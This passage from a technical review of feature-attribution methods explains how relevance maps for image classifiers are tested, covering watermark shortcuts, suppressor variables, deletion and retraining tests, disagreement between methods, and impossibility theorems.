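RDE minimises the distortion that remains when random values replace the unselected features, and the relevance-ordering test measures the same distortion. The 2021 paper describes the test as corresponding precisely to the trade-off between rate and distortion, and the ordering version of RDE directly minimises the test's average result. In the CartoonX experiments, the objective and the test also drew noise from the same distribution. Doing well on this test is therefore weak evidence that RDE explains classifiers better than methods built for other purposes. Accurate Shapley values, for example, do not necessarily rank the smallest sufficient set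 of features first.

The wins still show that gradient descent can find smaller sets than the competing maps do, which was not obvious because no algorithm can guarantee a nearly smallest set. The STL-10 results show that it doesn't always succeed, even by its own measure. If one accepts sufficiency as the meaning of relevance, the test is the right one, but the ranking might change with a different filling. Testing noise-based masks with generated fillings, and the reverse, would help to show whether it does.

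## Testing whether a map shows what the classifier learned

A method can do well on a test built around its own objective, as RDE does on the relevance-ordering test, without showing what a classifier has learned. The best-known evidence that relevance maps can show this comes from a case in which they led researchers to a fault nobody had noticed.

### The watermark on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of a picture as statistics and passes these to a linear model. The two classifiers were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5%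 for the Fisher vector classifier.

The network's LRP map of one photograph marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. The team then found similar watermarks on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse.

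Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. The map, the count and the edited pictures together justify the conclusion that the classifier relied on the watermark. The map drew attention to the watermark, the count showed that it was linked to the class, and the edited pictures showed that the classifier responded to it.

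The neural network did not use the watermark, and removing it changed neither the score nor the map. But it had learned a different shortcut from the padding in aeroplane pictures. The network took only square inputs, so the team had filled out the pictures by repeating their border pixels, which gave many aeroplane pictures plain blue strips. Grouping the aeroplane maps by similarity with a program revealed the problem, which nobody had noticed when inspecting the maps one by one. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

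These cases show that maps can help people find real faults in a classifier, but not how often a map would mark a watermark that the classifier ignores. Measuring that requires a comparison with classifiers trained on images where the watermark didn't help predict the class.

### Cats, dogs and a controlled watermark

A controlled version of the horse story followed in February 2026. The researchers took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, 128 pixels on a side, and added a pale, translucent logo with some text. They made three versions of the collection:

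- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so it is evidence for "dog".
- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats have it, so by itself it says nothing about the class.
- **No watermark:** none of the pictures have it.

They trained convolutional networks on each version and computed maps with Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP. As control maps, they used the output of an edge filter and the brightness of the picture, neither of which depends on the network.

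Each map's score is the average absolute relevance of the pixels in the watermark's area divided by the average over the whole picture. A score of 2 means the pixels in that area got, on average, twice as much absolute relevance as the average pixel in the picture. The table gives the average scores for cat pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
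| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

In the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods gave this area values between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark therefore increased the area's relevance under every kind of training, and the increase was largest in networks trained without it.

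The researchers summarised this with R², the share of the variation in these values that a given factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more relevance in the confounded networks, but the difference was far too small to be useful for a single map.

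The confounded networks did use the watermark. With watermarks in random positions, their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the test pictures no longer linked the watermark to dogs. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. The balanced networks had an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.89 on every version of the test.

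#### Brightness and the black baseline

The researchers conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience (how much a part of the picture stands out) and, to a minor degree, what the network learned. A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, supports this. In it, they changed the lightness of the whole picture. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. The AUROC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the link between lightness and class was removed. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of relevance on the lightness channel rose with the lightness of the picture, whether or not lightness had been informative during training.

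They also repeated the watermark experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But GradientSHAP and the ε rule now gave the watermark's area less relevance when the watermark was present, as did Integrated Gradients in the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave it more.

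This reversal occurs because all three methods, as used here, tend to give little relevance to values near zero. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding and close to zero in the reversed one. For these three methods, what the experiment calls salience depends partly on the choice of black as the baseline, and a different baseline might have changed the result.

#### How far the result reaches

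Using absolute values may hide a difference between the networks. A network trained on the balanced pictures might cancel the watermark, giving some of its pixels positive relevance and others negative relevance. If two watermark pixels have scores of +3 and −3, the scores add up to 0, which correctly indicates that the watermark had no overall effect, but their absolute values add up to 6. Two scores of +3 in a confounded network would also give 6. The signed total over the watermark might therefore separate the two kinds of network better than the published measure does.

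The 2% to 3% figure also somewhat understates the effect of training, because the calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark. Most of the variation comes from the watermark's presence, so training accounts for a smaller share. Adding the watermark to a cat picture raised the αβ value by 1.10 in the confounded networks and by 0.79 in the balanced ones, a difference that isn't negligible.

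But it rose by 2.05 in the networks trained without watermarks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high relevance reveals a learned shortcut. Some relevance may be justified, because an unfamiliar watermark does affect these networks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 when half of the pictures had a watermark. The map could therefore still describe one output correctly, but in that case a bright watermark in the map doesn't show what the network learned.

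The experiment used one small type of network with default settings, left out Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME, and didn't measure whether the cats and dogs got more relevance than the watermark. The horse study contains a partial counterexample. Its neural network, explained with the same αβ rule, gave the same map with and without the photographer's watermark, but that was one picture with a small watermark. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, is consistent with the new experiment. It found that popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge filters on images with known relevant features.

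Maps are still useful for finding candidate shortcuts, because a false alarm only leads to a further check. But the experiment casts doubt on treating a bright spot as proof of a shortcut without that check.

### Suppressors

A watermark in the balanced pictures may be useful to a network even though it says nothing about the class, because knowing where it is makes it possible to subtract it. A feature of this kind is called a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two measurements:

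x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The signal is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second measurement has no relation to the class, so a classifier that saw only x₂ could do no better than guess. But the classifier

f = x₁ − x₂

removes the noise and recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the input is (3, 2) and f = 1. The gradient is (1, −1), and gradient × input gives (3, −2). The feature that says nothing about the class gets two-thirds as much relevance as the one that carries the signal.

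Other methods also give the suppressor a nonzero score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (3, −2) because the classifier is linear. Shapley values with marginal replacement are the same if the noise averages zero. Conditional replacement brings the suppressor's score closer to zero but doesn't eliminate it. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the expected signal given only x₁ = 3 is about 0.64, and adding x₂ raises it to 1. The Shapley values are then about (0.82, 0.18).

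In practice the noise in the two measurements may be correlated without being identical. Wilming and colleagues show that the best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

1 to −c·s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With c = 0.9, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the ratio is 1 to −1.8, so the suppressor has the larger weight.

#### The case that this is an error

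Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that maps cannot serve most of their purposes if they give relevance to suppressors. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the class. Gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the common versions of SHAP all violate it.

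A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age is a risk factor or, knowing that it isn't, reject a good model. Similarly, a high score for sex doesn't prove that a model discriminates. The model may be using sex to correct another measurement, and removing sex from the inputs could make its predictions less fair.

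One remedy is to replace a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which Wilming and colleagues call the pattern. In the example, f equals the signal, so its covariance is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, and the pattern (1, 0) is zero for the suppressor. But the pattern is the same for every input, so it describes the data and the model as a whole and doesn't explain individual decisions.

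#### The case that the map is right

The opposing view is that a relevance map should describe the classifier, and this classifier subtracts x₂. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, which correctly describe how the model uses its inputs. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) have signals of 1 and −1. They belong to different classes and differ only in x₂, so a map that attributes none of the difference to x₂ can't explain why the classifier separates them.

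The sensitivity axiom of Integrated Gradients requires a nonzero score for x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0) and the input is (1, 2). The statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both.

The disagreement is about what it means to change x₂. If someone edits the recorded value from 2 to 3 and leaves x₁ alone, the score falls by 1. If the noise itself rises from 2 to 3, both measurements rise and the score stays at 1. The first change tests the classifier only as a function, while the second also takes into account how its inputs are produced. The dispute between marginal and conditional replacement for Shapley values is about a similar question.

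Each side answers its own question correctly, but it is a mistake to use either answer for the other question. The vector (3, −2) correctly describes the arithmetic in f but is a poor guide to what is associated with the class. Someone looking for shortcuts needs both kinds of information. They can get the second with a simple check of whether the marked feature is associated with the class in the data, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they counted the watermarks on horse pictures.

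*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods, including SHAP and LRP, failed to reject suppressors. But it described the effect of suppressors in practice as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

### Randomising the weights

If a map reflects what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in 2018. They randomised image networks one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, while those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same until the randomisation reached the lower layers.

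Guided backpropagation's maps looked the same after the network's upper layers were randomised, which was strong evidence against using them as explanations. A network with random upper layers can't recognise anything, so maps that don't change can't depend much on what those layers had learned. The result also fits the later finding that positive-only propagation rules lose information from the upper layers.

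The test made weight randomisation a routine check for new methods, but critics have since disputed its design. Passing it proves little, because a map of random noise, redrawn each time, would change completely and pass too. A sound method can also fail. When only the upper layers are randomised, the lower ones still respond strongly to the same parts of the picture, and strong responses tend to have a large influence on the output whatever weights come next, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected.

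The choice of test images also affects what a map shows. If the images are white digits on a black background coded as 0, gradient × input is zero everywhere outside the digit, so the map shows the digit's shape even if the gradients are random. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward routes through a network, which distinguishes trained from randomised networks even when their maps look alike.

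Weight randomisation takes little compute and is most useful for identifying methods whose maps barely depend on the network, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

### Deleting pixels

Deletion tests, which several of the earlier comparisons used, do produce a ranking. A common summary of how far the class score falls is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without the first k features)], for k = 1 to L

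averaged over many inputs. If the test removes the most relevant features first, a good map should give a high value. If it removes the least relevant first, a good map should give a low one.

The small network at (1, 2, 1) shows how these two versions can give different results. All three features are removed in turn by setting each to 0.

| Map | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
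| Gradient, (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Integrated Gradients, (1/3, 2/3, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient map outperforms Integrated Gradients in the first version because it removes x₃ first, and the score falls at once. Integrated Gradients removes x₂ first, which leaves the score unchanged because x₁ can replace x₂. In the second version, where lower is better, Integrated Gradients outperforms the gradient map. The gradient map first removes x₁ and x₂, which it marks as irrelevant, and the score drops by 1.

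Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found the same kind of reversal on real images. They tested four methods and an edge filter on a network that classified 86% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly, replacing up to 100 pixels in each of 10,000 test images. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input ranked highest with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the order was the opposite, and the edge filter, which does not use the network, was among the best.

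They trace part of this to the colour that replaces the removed pixels. Setting the pixels along an edge to the mean colour changes the edge's contrast without removing it, so a map that marks edges appears to have marked unimportant pixels. Removing large even-coloured areas, which such a map ranks as least relevant, does little damage. Replacing pixels with random colours destroys the edges more thoroughly.

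The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order for every picture and 0 if the orders are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. The method with the best average score may therefore give a worse map than another method for a particular picture. They studied one network and one dataset, and present the results as proof only that deletion tests can be unreliable.

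Suppressors also complicate deletion tests. For f = x₁ − x₂, with the signal as the target and noise of standard deviation 2 as before, the classifier makes no errors. Dropping x₁ from the formula raises the mean squared error to 5, and dropping x₂ raises it to 4. A deletion test based on these errors would penalise a map that gave the suppressor a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues conclude that such tests behave like relevance methods and share their tendency to assign relevance to suppressors, so they can't be used to decide whether doing so is correct.

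### Retraining after removal

A fall in the score after deletion may also mean only that the picture has become strange. Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with this by training a new network on pictures that already have pixels missing:

1. Compute a map for every training picture.
2. Replace the most relevant pixels in each picture, for example the top 30%.
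3. Train a new network with the same structure from the same starting point.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original.

If the maps marked the important pixels, a new network trained on pictures with those pixels removed should do much worse. Its errors can't come merely from being unused to missing pixels, since all its training pictures had pixels missing too.

Because ROAR retrains the classifier, it no longer tests the original one. Suppose someone removes the watermarks from the horse pictures and retrains the Fisher vector classifier. It could learn to use hurdles and riders instead and lose little accuracy. ROAR would then rate the watermark as unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels hold information that the rest of the picture doesn't, which depends more on the data than on the model.

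The missing pixels can also reveal the class. If the maps trace the outline of each animal, the new network can learn to recognise a cat or a dog from the shape of the replaced area. A precise map may then seem worse than a vague one. Tomsett and colleagues also note that ROAR can only evaluate a method over a whole dataset, not a single map, and that it needs a lot of computation because every removal level requires a new network.

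### Maps for an AI-image detector

The preprint *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a deletion test can depend on the classifier. The team built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews and asked whether a relevance map could serve as evidence when a customer appeals.

The detector first learned a shortcut of its own, because the real photographs were stored as WebP files and the generated ones as JPEGs. On held-out pictures in these formats, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When the team converted the generated pictures to WebP, the area fell to 0.7254. They found the shortcut by converting files rather than by looking at maps. A map may be little help with such a fault because traces of compression are spread over the whole picture. After two rounds of repairs, the detector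 responded better to unseen pictures in the same format.

They then blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the detector's logit fell. A map passed if the logit fell further than it did for a random map of the same picture, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. They tested 17 maps on 200 real photographs with a locally edited region and on 60 fully generated images. Two of the 17 maps, a blob in the centre and an edge map, were further controls that did not use the detector.

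| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, generated |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| Edge map | 0.015 | −0.037 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 | −0.058 |

Twelve of the 17 passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. The two controls never passed, and neither did any of the three methods related to Grad-CAM. On this detector, most of the maps contained information about the model that an edge filter doesn't provide. This result is more favourable than the one for cats and dogs, but the question was easier. The test shows that blurring the marked regions affects the score more than blurring random ones, but it doesn't show that the marked regions are what the detector learned to look for.

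Maps from the same methods failed the deletion test on the team's earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Its output hardly changed no matter what was blurred, so no map had a measurable advantage over a random one. A failed deletion test may therefore mean that the classifier barely responds to these inputs, rather than that the method is bad.

The highest point of the edge map fell inside the edited region in 65% of the photographs, compared with 60.5% for occlusion, although blurring the regions the edge map highlighted had no clear effect on the score. The edits were often large, central objects with strong outlines, so a map could locate them without using any information from the detector.

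Passing this test is a modest achievement, because the maps only had to beat a random map and the team replaced regions only with blur. Blur probably also favours occlusion, which used blur to make its maps. When the team replaced regions with the mean colour in a check on the earlier detector, the advantage of one family of maps became a disadvantage. The team did not repeat that check on the repaired detector or test whether the maps help a person judge an appeal.

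## What the methods share and where they differ

At (1, 2, 1) the small network outputs 1.5. The methods described so far produce at least nine different maps of that one score.

| Question | Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient, SmoothGrad (σ = 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Contribution | Gradient × input, basic LRP rule | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
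| | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| | Positive-only LRP rule | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 1.50 |
| | Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RISE | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| | LIME (kernel width 0.25) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| | Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Sufficiency | Preservation mask (λ₁ = 0.3) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | – |
| | RDE (λ = 0.1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |

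Every map that needs a baseline or replacement value uses zero, except RDE, which randomly keeps each free feature's value or sets it to zero. Grad-CAM is missing because the network has no grid of feature maps. Two rows fit their category poorly, because guided backpropagation gives the slopes of an altered network and RISE doesn't divide the score.

The contribution maps differ most. Ancona and colleagues point out that an occlusion score is the feature's value times its average slope as that feature alone grows from zero. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are also a value times a slope, so the methods differ only in where they measure the slope. For x₁, whose value is 1, the slopes are:

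- **Gradient × input:** 0, the slope at the input itself.
- **Integrated Gradients:** 1/3, the average while all three features grow together.
- **Occlusion:** 0, the average while x₁ grows and x₂ stays at 2.
- **Shapley value:** 1/2, because x₁ grows with x₂ at 0 in half of the orders (slope 1) and with x₂ at 2 in the other half (slope 0).

In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so all four methods would agree. They disagree here because the network's slope changes between the baseline and the input.

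### Access, assumptions and cost

The passes in the last column are for one map and use the typical settings from the earlier sections.

| Family | Access | Assumption about the model | Assumption about the data | What stands for absence | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradients | Useful slopes near the input | Small changes are the ones that matter | Nothing | 1 / 1; SmoothGrad 10–50 of each |
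| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Slopes almost everywhere on the path | Values between baseline and input make sense | The baseline | 20–300 of each |
| Grad-CAM | A late layer and its gradients | Each cell reflects the patch beneath it | Relevant regions are larger than a cell | Nothing | 1 / 1, partial |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | Weights and all units | Every layer has a suitable rule | For DeepLIFT, a meaningful baseline | Zero or the baseline | 1 / 1; DeepLIFT 2 / 1 |
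| Occlusion, RISE | Scores only | Scores stay meaningful with parts missing | Neighbouring pixels belong together | A colour, blur or generated filling | 197–442 / 0; RISE 4,000–8,000 / 0 |
| Optimised masks | Scores and gradients | As for occlusion | Relevant regions have smooth outlines | Blur or a colour | About 300 of each |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Scores only | As for occlusion; LIME also needs a roughly additive score | Segments suit the decision; marginal replacement suits independent features | A colour or values from the data | About 1,000 / 0 for LIME |
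| RDE | Weights and all units | Roughly normal values in each layer | A sensible reference distribution | Random values | One of each per step, about 50 steps on digits |

The transformer versions of LRP belong in the same row as the original, but the conservative ones also hold the attention weights fixed. The methods that need the least access to the model tend to require the most computation, because they must run it more times as the number of patches or segments grows.

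### A linear model in some neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods all approximate the classifier f with a linear model g. Each method makes altered copies of the input and chooses the g with the smallest average loss over them. The loss measures how much f and g differ, either in their outputs or in their slopes.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What g has to match |
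|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with Gaussian noise) | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by almost 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Features switched one at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features removed, LIME's weights | Outputs |
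| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, Shapley weights | Outputs |

In the small network, matching the slopes along the line from zero to (1, 2, 1) gives the weights 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying them by the input values gives the Integrated Gradients map.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear model fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. The best explanation is therefore defined only for a given neighbourhood. For example, the formula 1 + 0.5·x₃ fits the small network exactly around (1, 2, 1), but at (0, 0, 1) it gives 1.5 while the network outputs 0.5. No other linear formula fits everywhere. If x₁ + x₂ can be anything from 0 to 3, even the best one has a worst error of 1/3.

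Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by testing whether a method can recover f when f is itself linear. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't settle what a relevance map should measure. Recovering the investment model from earlier means returning its slopes, which don't show how much each investment contributed.

Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this framework. Masks and RDE don't either, because they select features instead of fitting a linear model. A method outside the framework can still produce the same map as one inside it, as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did for the small network.

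### Removing features

*Explaining by Removing* and a shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), cover 26 methods with a different framework. Each method makes three choices:

1. How to remove features, for example by setting them to zero or drawing values from the data.
2. Which behaviour of the model to study, such as its score for one input or its performance over a dataset.
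3. How to summarise each feature's influence on that behaviour.

The first two choices define a function that assigns a number to every set of features. For the small network, if removing a feature means setting it to zero and the behaviour is f, that function is the list of eight scores used earlier for RISE. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and the Shapley value all summarise this list, so their maps differ only because of the third choice.

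Researchers can also recombine the choices, for example by using LIME's regression with generated fillings instead of flat colours. They can then test whether a method's advantage comes from its fillings or its summary.

The framework covers only what is in the list of scores. Two networks can have the same eight scores but different slopes between those scores, and Integrated Gradients would give them different maps. The list also contains nothing about hidden units, so the framework doesn't cover LRP.

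### Five choices behind a map

Sarpong and Commey cover more families by listing five choices that a method may have to make:

- **Value function:** what does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- **Reference:** what is the input compared with?
- **Path:** which inputs lie between the reference and the input?
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as nearby?
- **Conservation rule:** what quantity passes back through the layers?

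Shapley values depend mainly on the first choice, Integrated Gradients on the second and third, LIME on the fourth and LRP on the fifth. The list helps explain why two maps differ, but it leaves out the objective of a mask search, so a deletion mask and a preservation mask can share all five choices and still mark different features.

When two maps disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing the value functions and baselines and measuring each method's approximation error. They recommend reporting a real disagreement only if these match. They also state a stronger principle, that disagreement between methods with different choices reflects those choices and not the model.

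The procedure is good advice, but the principle is overstated, because disagreement between methods can be informative. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline measure slopes in different places, but they always agree on a linear model. If they disagree, the network must be nonlinear somewhere between zero and the input. In the small network, the difference between (0, 0, 0.5) and (1/3, 2/3, 1/2) could reveal saturation to someone who didn't know the network's formula.

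### Disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

Of the 25 interviewees, 21 relied mainly on the top features, usually the first five to ten, and regarded different top features as a disagreement. Nineteen looked for different signs. One interviewee, for example, had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one map and against it in another. Eighteen looked for a different order among the top features, and 16 for a different order between particular features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 thought the relevance values themselves weren't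 comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two maps have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For the small network, the top two features (k = 2) are x₂ and x₃ under Integrated Gradients, and x₂ and x₁ under the positive-only LRP rule. The lists share one feature, so the feature agreement is 1/2. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to hold the same position in both lists, and it is 1/2 because x₂ comes first in both. The rank correlation over all three features is 0.5.

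The team applied the measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models, including decision trees, image networks and recurrent networks. The methods often disagreed, for every type of data and across model types. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting maps and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

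These results show that disagreement is a common practical problem, but not that any of the maps was wrong. Methods that measure different things can disagree even when we compare ranks instead of raw numbers, as when sensitivity and contribution rank the two investments in opposite orders. The low overlap that Garreau and Mardaoui found between LIME and Integrated Gradients could likewise come from an error in one of the maps or from the methods measuring different things.

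### What a complete map leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, like Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a slightly higher income would help someone whose loan application failed.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. Completeness then leaves no freedom, because the only relevance score has to be

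φ = f(x) − f(x′)

This is a difference between two outputs, and it says nothing about the slope at x. Here are four models with the baseline x′ = 0 and the input x = 1:

| Model | Around x = 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 1.5x up to 0.8, then 2 − x | Falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 1.25x up to 0.8, then 1 | Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: 1 − 0.25x up to 0.8, then x | Rises | 1 | 1 | 0 |

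Models A, B and C have the same relevance score, but raising x a little raises the output in A, lowers it in B and doesn't change it in C. Models A and D are identical around x = 1 but have different scores. So a positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. SHAP has the same problem, with the average output over the reference data in place of f(0).

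Linearity extends the argument to many inputs. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, linearity requires that each feature get the score it would get from its own function alone. A model that depends only on income then reduces to the one-input case.

The theorem itself concerns tests. A user has two hypotheses about the model, say "rising" and "falling", and decides between them by looking only at the map. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models that fit the second. For any complete and linear method,

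specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. Models A and B show why no test can do better. Because they have the same map, a test that returns "rising" for A with 90% probability does the same for B, and so is right about B only 10% of the time.

The theorem requires that at least part of the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood in question and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions like these four. ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the map determines the slope.

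Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They are 1, −1 and 0 for models A, B and C, which is correct for small enough changes, though how small depends on the model. Han and colleagues had shown that every linear explanation fails in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can fail in the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

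#### Worst cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often such methods fail, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider random models, such as f = a·x² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the relevance score is 0.4a − 1. The slope and score have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for about 30% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues give a general range of 25% to 50%, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. A single baseline at 0.8 meets their stated condition for this range, yet the score has the wrong sign for only about 2% of the models.

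The experiments tested whether the map could be used to predict whether raising a feature would help more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They used trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test inputs for each. The correct answers came from varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the output.

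SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but were also close to chance on images. LIME added Gaussian noise to the inputs in these experiments, so its results don't carry over to the usual version, which removes segments. The image results don't show how well a map identifies an important region, because they concern single pixels, and changing one pixel slightly tends to have very little effect.

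#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a range of δ, for example, one can try n random values in that range. Suppose that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and that only changes of at least ε count. The test then never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

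1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs give about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. The estimate for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, is roughly 20,000 runs.

Direct queries are clearly better for answering a question one already has, but they don't help one find the question. The horse study used a map to find its question, then answered it with edited pictures.

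One can defend complete maps as showing how the difference between f(x) and the baseline score divides among the features, which is a different question from those the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't show that this division is wrong, but people do use the maps for the questions it covers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

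Another option is to assume more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that explanations of single decisions become informative only with some assumption that the decision function is simple or robust. In the one-input example, knowing that f never changes direction between the baseline and the far side of the neighbourhood would exclude models B and D, and a positive score would then at least rule out a fall. However, such an assumption needs to be justified for the network in question, and the map alone can't justify it.

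### Rankings of correlated features

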